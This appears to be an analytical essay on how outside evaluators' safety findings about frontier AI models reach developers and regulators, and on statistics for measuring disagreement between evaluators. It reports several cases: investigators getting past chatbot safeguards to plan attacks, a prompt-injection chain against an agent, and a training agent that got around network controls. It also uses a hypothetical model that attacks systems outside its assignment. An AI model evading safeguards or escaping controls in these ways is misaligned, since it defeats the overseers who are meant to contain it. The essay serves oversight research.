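A test finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. An outside evaluator first has to report the finding to the developer, whose staff decide whether it reaches a threshold in the company's safety framework. If they decide it doesn't, an official may be able to demand action, but usually only if the finding meets conditions set by law. Someone then has to change the model or its safeguards, and someone has to test whether the change worked.

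Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that leads up to a decision on release. The cycle can stop at any handover, because the person who receives a finding may not accept that kind of evidence. If there are four handovers and each independently succeeds 70% of the time, only about 24% of findings (0.7⁴) would lead to a fix that somebody has checked.

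### From the evaluator to the developer

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal material, can learn things that outsiders cannot, but their contracts may stop them from telling anyone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which can let a developer prevent the publication of adverse findings but may also persuade a reluctant company to take part. METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR acknowledged that the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

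A developer may also have its own staff decide how serious an outside evaluator's result is. At Google DeepMind, internal experts used outside evaluators' analyses and raw data to rate the severity of the harms under the company's framework, and wrote the reports themselves, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The staff know the framework well and can compare results from several evaluators. But an evaluator who considers a result alarming cannot make the company rate it as severe.

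Outside results are also in the minority. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. A worrying outside result may therefore reach the developer's managers alongside several reassuring internal ones that measured something else.

Developers can accept that a test happened and still dispute what it proves. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They used two to plan an attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each product refused some requests, but the investigators got around its safeguards in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms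 Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. The small sample matters for estimating how often the safeguards fail, but much less for showing that they can fail, which takes only one successful attempt. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from, because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. This objection is stronger, because a model adds little danger by repeating what an attacker could easily find elsewhere. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

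*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to an arrangement in which outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous while the developer carries on, and argues that the developer should have to prove that the model is safe. Doubt about a finding does favour release now. But reversing the burden would be hard to do fairly, because nobody has a test that could establish safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much beyond the settings of the test.

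### Thresholds that are too vague to cross

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in established risk management, an organisation sets a limit on the risk it will accept before it analyses the risk. Its staff can then compare a finding with a limit they did not choose in response to it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety practices for advanced AI often depart from such methods or even undermine them.

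*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set thresholds in pairs, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can take control of half of a set of defended computer networks, its safeguards must stop 99% of attempts to use it for hacking. If they stopped only 95%, the developer would have to pause. An outsider could check both numbers, but couldn't check a promise to add "appropriate" safeguards if the model creates "severe" risk.

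Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often used subjective words without a measurable condition.

Many of the frameworks also do not specify how the company must respond to a finding. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so a finding that Larkfield's model is dangerous would matter less if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

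These scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

A later assessment found similar weaknesses. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. The other five companies received a D or lower. The institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal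 body that reviews safety decisions. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

A developer can act on a vague threshold if it wants to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It had concluded this the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. After more tests, it declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. Much of the evidence came from inside OpenAI, in a category that the framework already tracked, and OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. An outside evaluator with the same results might have had to argue for weeks about what they meant.

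OpenAI has since proposed a threshold that would be much easier to measure. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, was the most promising basis for thresholds that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 4 if it always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it always gives it a probability of one half.

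Engineers can calculate a model's perplexity precisely, but the number would not change if a government institute discovered that the model could break into banks. OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Outside findings could matter there, but someone would first have to define "sufficient."

### One cyber finding under different rules

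Suppose the government institute gives Larkfield's model standard hacking tools, switches off its safeguards and asks it to break into 20 simulated company networks with ordinary defences. The model takes over nine of them without human help, in one case by using a previously unknown flaw.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging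 Face* (2026), so these definitions may change.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers known weapons and the second covers new ones.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. A signatory must assess the risk of cyber attacks, define measurable risk tiers, and hold back or withdraw a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. METR's (2025) template for a framework under the code includes sections on accepting risk, using outside assessors and updating the model report.

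California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

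| Rule | Trigger | Response required | Does Larkfield's finding require action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, among others | Sufficient safeguards before release | Probably |
| OpenAI's Critical | Exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, among others | Safeguards during development too | No, because the model used only one unknown flaw |
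| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Serious help with known or new chemical and biological weapons | Stronger protections | No, because the finding is about hacking |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk that the developer judges unacceptable under its own tiers | Reduce the risk, or hold back or withdraw the model | A new assessment, and more if the finding crosses a tier |
| California's SB 53 | Failure to follow the developer's own framework, or a critical safety incident | Follow the framework and report incidents | Only if Larkfield's framework promises it |
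| New York's RAISE Act | A serious safety incident, among others | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | No incident report, because the attacks were simulated |

Only OpenAI's High level would probably require Larkfield to add safeguards, but OpenAI's framework does not bind Larkfield. Under the European and Californian rules, the answer mostly depends on Larkfield's own document. If Larkfield defined its threshold as taking over half of a set of defended networks, nine out of 20 would fall just short. If it had written "a meaningful share", its managers and the institute could argue until after the release about whether the result met the threshold.

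Larkfield could also accept every number in the report and still dispute the institute's choice of targets, by denying that networks with ordinary defences are "reasonably well-defended". The institute could have avoided this by recording each network's defences and asking Larkfield before the test whether they were strong enough to count. Agreement is much harder to reach once the result is known, because each side then knows which answer it wants.

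Even with clearer targets, a finding might not lead to a decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. A test showing this might worry a government without reaching the framework's High threshold. The commentary also says it is very unclear how much assurance is needed that safeguards against misuse work, so even a developer that accepts a finding may not know when it has done enough.

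The answers change if the model leaves the simulation and breaks into a real company's computers. Under the EU code, Larkfield would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test of that behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might therefore go unreported in California unless it met one of the other definitions.

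Officials can also act without waiting for a threshold. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The department cited national security and used its powers over exports, according to the Future of Life Institute. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These actions can be powerful, but evaluators cannot easily predict which findings will lead to them.

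Federal review of new models remains hard to predict because the White House has not published its testing framework. Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government gave the group Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but these revealed very little of the framework. Evaluators who do not know the conditions for blocking a release cannot design tests to check whether a model meets them.

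Governments may also depend on the developer to tell them that a problem exists. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic committed to notifying a government body if a model needed protections above its ASL-2 standard, a basic level in its framework at the time. If an outside evaluator thought that a model needed stronger protections and Anthropic disagreed, the commitment would not have applied.

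### How often developers respond in public

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors for the Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies and policymakers had acted on outside findings. It identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

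The researchers then kept only findings that were adverse empirical results about an identifiable model or developer and that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. This left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

Casper and colleagues counted a company response only if it was specific and proportionate. The company had to publicly document a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not qualify.

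| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying company response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Findings with documented policy uptake | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

The study counts a finding as having no qualifying response even if the company fixed the problem privately because a public description would help attackers, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. The 86% figure therefore does not measure how many dangers developers ignored. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems with no qualifying response, the share of significant-risk findings without any fix would fall to 43%. Bringing that share below half would require at least 65 such fixes.

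Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 154 flaws they fixed. A government institute that found one of the flaws cannot learn from the public record whether it needs to test for it again, and customers cannot tell whether a company that announced no fixes has made any.

The count may also be too generous in some cases, because the definition requires public documentation of a measure but not evidence that it worked. A company that announced a safeguard and credited the evaluator could be counted among the 25 even if the safeguard later proved easy to defeat.

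The policy figures have a different weakness. A government might use many findings together to justify a law, which would make it hard to document a connection between any one finding and one action. An official may also take a finding seriously but have no power to act on it. Even so, one binding action is strikingly little for more than three years of work, during which American and British institutes tested many of the most capable models.

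### Fixes that followed government tests

Developers have credited government testers with finding problems that the developers then fixed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that manipulated the AI agent could take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report.

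Anthropic described a larger change in the same month. American and British government testers had found a way to hide harmful requests on many topics from its safeguards. Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking each version separately.

Both cases involved a specific attack that the developer could reproduce, and the first would have harmed OpenAI's customers. Fixing such a flaw protects revenue as well as the public. The testers also worked with the companies before publication, so nobody had to admit to an unresolved problem. These conditions are much less common when an evaluator finds that a model has become good at hacking in general, because the developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at legitimate programming.

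The replies to the GAO were less specific. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI described their work to strengthen safeguards, but MeriTalk reported no particular fix for the methods the investigators had used. The GAO sensibly withheld them from its public report, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether any later safeguard would block those methods.

OpenAI responded quickly to an incident in September 2026 partly because it handled every step itself. An AI agent in a training run got around the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's account of OpenAI's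 safety procedures.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It could decide this within 11 days because it owned the computers, the logs and the model, and did not need an outsider to prove that the incident reached a threshold. Because such a pause delays work, a company will not always put safety ahead of its schedule when it finds a problem itself.

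### Checking whether the fix worked

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI keeps testing its research containment by having groups of its strongest models try to break out, and it uses outside testers before releasing its most capable models.

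A developer's internal check of a fix can find many faults, but the people who design the check may share the blind spots of those who built the safeguard. The outside evaluator who found the original problem knows how to reproduce it but may no longer have access to the model when the fix is ready. In that case, the developer decides both what to fix and whether the fix is good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessments can support safeguard checks as well as initial capability tests. After testing the safeguards, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how it deploys the model and on the wider risk landscape. An evaluator may therefore show that a safeguard still fails, but the developer may consider the failure rate acceptable.

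A short retest can also make an ineffective fix look successful. The institute saw Larkfield's model attack computers outside its assignment in 3% of runs. Suppose Larkfield then adds a filter, repeats the test 50 times and sees no attacks. If the filter has no effect and the true rate is still 3%, the chance of seeing no attacks is 0.97^50, or about 22%. With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

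Larkfield needs even more runs for evidence that the rate is very low, not just lower than before. After 300 runs without an attack, a true rate as high as 1% would still be just about plausible. A manager with a release date to meet may prefer the 50-run test, report truthfully that it found no attacks, and close the case.

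## Detecting and measuring disagreement between metrics

Larkfield, the government institute and the auditor could look for conflicts between their measures before a release, when none of them has a result to defend yet. They would need to do six things.

1. List the measures that each organisation uses, including those by which it judges its own staff, and the decision that each measure feeds.
2. Sort the measures into a common set of categories.
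3. Mark the categories that nobody measures and the measures that conflict.
4. Have several evaluators test the same version of the model.
5. Find the source of any disagreement.
6. Compare the measures with what happens after release.

No AI overseer appears to have published results from the whole procedure, but researchers have tried parts of it on company ratings, hospital ratings and automated safety judges. Laboratories routinely carry out the fourth step.

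### Mapping measures to decisions

For each measure, the organisations should record who receives it, what that person can decide, and what value would change the decision. If Larkfield's board would release the model whether the attack rate was 1% or 10%, the rate does not affect the release decision, even if the company says it does.

The categories can come from existing lists. Issues in Science and Technology describes six kinds of monitoring from the NIST report on deployed AI: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An overseer would have to add dangerous capabilities, which matter before release, and actor metrics such as speed.

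Suppose Larkfield also ran its own test for attacks outside the assignment and found them in 1% of runs. A simplified map would look like this.

| Category | Larkfield | Institute | Auditor | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 78% of tasks | None | None | Single source |
| Attacks outside the assignment | 1% of runs | 3% of runs | None | Disagreement |
| Repeat tests after late changes | None | None | One step missed | Single source |
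| Time spent testing | Fewer days is better | More runs is better | Report on time | Conflict |
| Many copies working together | None | None | None | Gap |
| Customers' use after six months | None | None | None | Gap |

Conflicts are harder to find than gaps, which are easy to see once somebody has written down the category. One way to find conflicts is to consider how a few changes that Larkfield might realistically make would affect every measure. For example, an extra week of testing would improve the institute's evidence but make Larkfield miss its date. Larkfield's filter against attacks would improve one system metric and worsen another. If the organisations can estimate how much each kind of work raises each measure, the congruence formula shows how closely two measures reward the same mix of work.

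Organisations may leave actor metrics off the list, especially embarrassing ones, and outsiders can recover only some of them from public documents.

### Six ratings of the same companies

The 1% and 3% attack rates could differ for several reasons, as could any two ratings. Finance researchers have worked out how to separate these reasons. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score companies on matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and how the board is run, and investors use them to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies. The correlation between two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99. One ESG rater could place a company in its top tenth while another placed it below average.

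Berg and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope:** the raters consider different things. One includes lobbying and another does not.
- **Measurement:** they consider the same thing but use different indicators. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Weight:** they attach different importance to the same thing.

To separate these, the researchers collected all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They put each indicator in only one category, and created a new category whenever at least two raters measured something that no existing category covered. They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. Finally, they estimated each rater's weights by finding the combination of category scores that best reproduced its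 overall ratings. The estimates explained 79% to 99% of the variation in those ratings.

Under the rule for creating categories, the map includes only what somebody already measures, which is a drawback for AI oversight. The rule would never have produced the two empty rows in Larkfield's table. Those rows have to be found in other ways, for example by reviewing past incidents or asking customers and security experts what worries them.

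Once the scores and weights are known, the difference between raters a and b for one company splits into three parts:

R_a − R_b = scope + measurement + weight

scope = C_a,ex · w_a,ex − C_b,ex · w_b,ex

measurement = (C_a,com − C_b,com) · w*

weight = C_a,com · (w_a,com − w*) − C_b,com · (w_b,com − w*)

R is a rating, C is a list of category scores, and w is a list of weights. The label "com" marks categories that both raters cover, and "ex" marks those that only one of them covers. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The researchers estimate the compromise weights w* from both raters' data together. Applying the same w* to both sets of scores leaves only differences in measurement.

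### Two invented safety ratings

Suppose raters A and B each publish a safety rating of AI developers, in which zero is average. Both cover safeguards and the control of AI agents. Only A covers incident reporting, and only B covers the security of model weights. They score the developer Larkfield as follows.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
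| Control of agents | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incident reporting | 1.0 | 0.2 | None | None |
| Security of model weights | None | None | −0.5 | 0.2 |

A's rating is 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.10, well above average, and B's is 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.10 = −0.20, slightly below average. For simplicity, w* is the average of the two raters' weights, which is 0.4 for each shared category.

- Scope: 1.0 × 0.2 − (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30
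- Measurement: (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.4 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.80
- Weight: (1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) − (−0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20

The parts add up to the full difference of 1.30. Most of it arises because A and B scored the same safeguards and controls differently. If they adopted the same weights, they would still differ by 1.10.

One company could be unusual, so Berg and colleagues calculate each source's share across all the companies. The share due to measurement is

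Cov(R_a − R_b, measurement) / Var(R_a − R_b)

Var is the variance, which shows how widely the differences spread, and Cov is the covariance, which shows how much the measurement part varies with the total difference. Suppose the same calculation gives these results for two other invented developers, Ashby and Denholm.

| Developer | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
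| Larkfield | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Ashby | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
| Denholm | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Every column averages zero, so the shares can be calculated without first subtracting the averages. Multiplying each measurement part by its total and adding the products gives 1.04 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.63. The squared totals add up to 1.69 + 1.00 + 0.09 = 2.78. Measurement therefore accounts for 1.63/2.78, or 59%, of the disagreement. The same method gives 27% for scope and 14% for weight.

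### What the decomposition found

For the real ESG ratings, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement on average, scope 38% and weight only 6%. An investor can easily recalculate two ratings with the same weights, but this would remove little of the disagreement. Raters disagreed even about matters of public record, such as whether a company separates the jobs of chief executive and chair, where their scores had a correlation of 0.59.

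The averages don't show how much the sources of disagreement vary between pairs of ratings. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same provider that probably use similar data to cover different subjects. Measurement accounted for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv.

The split between scope and measurement also depends on how finely the researchers draw the categories. If two raters study different parts of a supply chain and both parts fall under one "supply chain" category, the difference counts as measurement. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had none in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. A second statistical method found scope as important as measurement. Weight mattered little under either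 method, so that is the safest of the three findings.

Part of the measurement disagreement followed a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. A rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Allowing for each rater's general opinion of each company raised this to 62%. One possible cause is that raters assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so an analyst who admires a company may judge everything it does favorably.

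An AI evaluator could develop the same habit after years of pleasant dealings with Larkfield's staff. Having different people score each category, without seeing the other scores, would probably help. It would not help if the scoring rules were the cause, for example by automatically giving a developer that declines to answer questions a low mark in every category.

The ESG study's method cannot be applied directly to AI because there are too few developers. The Future of Life Institute's July panel graded nine companies, and dozens of weights cannot be estimated from nine ratings. AI raters would have to publish their weights and category scores instead. The panel, like Stelling and colleagues, ranked Anthropic's safety framework first, but this agreement does not show that they measured the same things.

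Ratings that disagree can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores still contain useful information, especially about the relationship between scores and stock returns. In the invented example, someone who knows that A and B differ mainly over safeguards and the control of agents knows to examine those two things first.

### Four lists of good hospitals

*National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four ratings that American patients can consult when they choose a hospital: U.S. News, Healthgrades, Leapfrog and Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, two systems agreed on only 85 and three systems on only 3, according to NEJM Journal Watch. No hospital was a high performer in all four.

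Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the ratings cover. J. Matthew Austin, who led the study, told The Hospitalist that U.S. News tries to identify the best centres for the most complicated cases, while Leapfrog concentrates on freedom from harm, such as errors and infections. A hospital can be excellent at rare heart operations but poor at preventing infections. Patients who need a rare operation could sensibly use a different list from those who need a routine one.

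The format of the ratings also limits how far they can agree. Healthgrades named 100 hospitals, so at least 744 of the 844 could not have been on its list, however good they were. The small overlap therefore exaggerates the disagreement about quality. Healthcare Dive reported that some hospitals near the top of one rating were near the bottom of another, which is better evidence of conflict because a short list cannot explain it.

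Austin and colleagues counted overlaps between hospital ratings and offered likely reasons for the disagreements, but did not calculate how much each reason contributed. That calculation requires each system's detailed scores and methods, and Healthgrades did not publish how it adjusted for patients' risks. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015) reported that the researchers asked all the systems to make their methods fully public. If an AI evaluator publishes only a grade, developers have the same problem as the hospitals, which could not tell from conflicting ratings what to improve.

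### Agreement beyond chance

Many AI evaluations end with a judge sorting answers into "safe" and "unsafe". Counting how often two judges give the same label can be a misleading way to compare them when one label is rare. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that labels every answer safe will agree with a perfect judge 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

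κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of answers that both judges label the same way. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share they would label the same way by chance if each assigned "unsafe" labels at random, but at its own actual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0.

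*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three automated judges: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The study put 346 harmful questions to five AI models, with and without documents the models could consult, and had every judge label every answer. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs.

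LlamaGuard labelled 14.1% of answers unsafe and WildGuard 19.6%. By chance, both would label 0.141 × 0.196 = 2.8% of answers unsafe and 0.859 × 0.804 = 69.1% safe, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is about 0.72. Their kappa of 0.66 then implies that they agreed on about 90% of answers. By the same calculation, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma agreed on about 86%, but they both flagged fewer than 40% of the answers that at least one of them flagged as unsafe. For someone using the judges to find dangerous answers, this overlap matters much more than the overall agreement.

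The overall rates of unsafe labels also concealed large differences between subjects.

| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Chemical weapons | 16% | 33% | 19% |
| Cyber attacks | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| Financial crimes | 17% | 1% | 23% |
| Fraud and scams | 15% | 0.2% | 16% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Fraud fits none of these well, so the disagreement about fraud looks like a difference in scope. The judges' disagreement about chemical weapons is harder to explain by scope and may reflect different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

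The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three judges did. A majority vote works best when every judge covers the subject. On questions about fraud, ShieldGemma almost never flagged an answer, so in effect both of the other judges had to flag it for it to count as unsafe.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. In a separate check, humans and an AI judge sorted answers into several kinds of refusal and compliance. They agreed on 85% of answers, about the same as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, but their kappa was higher, at 0.71 to 0.73, because the labels were more evenly spread and chance agreement was lower. Evaluators should therefore publish the full counts along with kappa and be wary of comparing kappas between tests with very different shares of unsafe answers.

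Whether a kappa of 0.47 is good enough depends on the use. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the three judges' results generally showed the same trends when averaged over many answers, so a researcher asking whether documents make models less safe could use any of them. An official deciding whether one particular answer broke a rule could not treat the judges as interchangeable.

### Several evaluators and one model

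Kappa compares labels. For scores, evaluators can borrow a method from chemistry and engineering called interlaboratory comparison. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each one measures its sample several times. The results contain two kinds of variation:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

The within-laboratory variance, s_r², shows how much results differ when one laboratory repeats a measurement. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², shows how much laboratories differ from one another beyond this variation. Their sum, the reproducibility variance s_R², shows how much a single result might have differed if another laboratory had made the measurement.

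Suppose three evaluators each run a hacking test four times on the same version of Larkfield's model. The first gets scores of 40, 42, 44 and 42%, the second 48, 50, 52 and 50%, and the third 56, 58, 60 and 58%. Within each set the variance is 2.67, so one evaluator's results typically vary by √2.67, or 1.6 points. The averages are 42, 50 and 58, and their variance is 64. Run-to-run variation accounts for 2.67/4 = 0.67 of that, which leaves 63.3 for the between-evaluator variance, s_L². The reproducibility variance is 2.67 + 63.3 = 66, and its square root is 8.1 points.

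The first evaluator could honestly report 42%, give or take a point or two, and the third could report 58% with the same margin. Extra runs would not make their results agree. The average of 100 runs by one evaluator would still have a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate of what evaluators in general would find. Twelve runs split among three evaluators would reduce it to 4.6 points.

Three evaluators give only a rough idea of how much evaluators in general differ. If their averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as several times 8. Few government institutes and independent evaluators have the necessary skills and access, so most AI comparisons will have this problem.

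The organiser must also choose what to hold fixed. If every evaluator uses the same tasks, harness and token budget, the remaining variation shows how well the written instructions control the result. If evaluators use their own methods, the variation shows how much a decision might depend on which evaluator the developer invited. Starting with every setting fixed and then freeing one at a time can identify the cause of a disagreement. For example, if scores agree until the evaluators switch to their own harnesses, the harness is the likely cause.

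An international network of government AI institutes has tried joint tests. In November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a text it was given.

Singapore led a second exercise in 2025, which tested two models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and used an AI judge and human annotators. They found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. They called for translations that fit the local culture and for clearer instructions to annotators.

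The languages, translations and annotators all differed in this exercise, so their effects are difficult to separate. If a model looks less safe in Kiswahili than in French, the model may really behave worse, the translated prompts may be blunter, or the annotators may be stricter. To tell these apart, two teams would have to translate and judge the same language independently. That would double the work for each language, but doing it for even one or two languages would show how much the teams differ.

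A third exercise, in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks by AI agents. Participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on comparing the models. This was sensible, since a difference between teams' results means little until they know how much of it comes from their methods. But the network does not appear to have published a reproducibility variance for any of the three exercises, so officials still cannot tell how much a result might change if another country's institute ran the test.

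### Signs that a metric is wearing out

A metric that evaluators agree on today may stop working as developers adapt to it. Gasser and co-authors argue in Issues in Science and Technology that oversight bodies should regularly check whether each metric still measures what it was meant to measure. They list four warning signs. Each can also have a harmless explanation, so it should lead to a further check rather than an immediate verdict.

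| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores suddenly reach the top of the scale | Models have mastered the skill | Try harder tasks of the same kind |
| The leading models' scores bunch together | The models are about equally good | Compare them on a different test |
| Scores improve but results in real use do not | Users need time to change how they work | Study the same users for longer |
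| Test material appears in the training data | It had little effect on the score | Compare old questions with new ones |

Rankings are unreliable when scores are bunched together, even if nobody has gamed the test. At a score of 97% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so a model in first place with 98% may be no better than one in fifth place with 96%.

Suppose Larkfield's model answers 90% of 200 old questions correctly but only 75% of 200 new ones. Chance alone would very rarely produce a 15-point gap, but the new questions might be harder. An older model, trained before anyone published the old ones, can help settle this. If its score falls by 3 points on the new questions, difficulty probably explains about 3 of the 15 points, and earlier exposure to the old questions may explain much of the rest.

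The comparison with real use is the most important of the four and the hardest to make. Suppose Larkfield's customers use the model in 10,000 sessions that closely resemble the institute's simulation. At the simulation's 3% attack rate, there would be about 300 attacks, but Larkfield has received six reports. The simulated rate may be too high, or customers may have noticed only a small fraction of the attacks.

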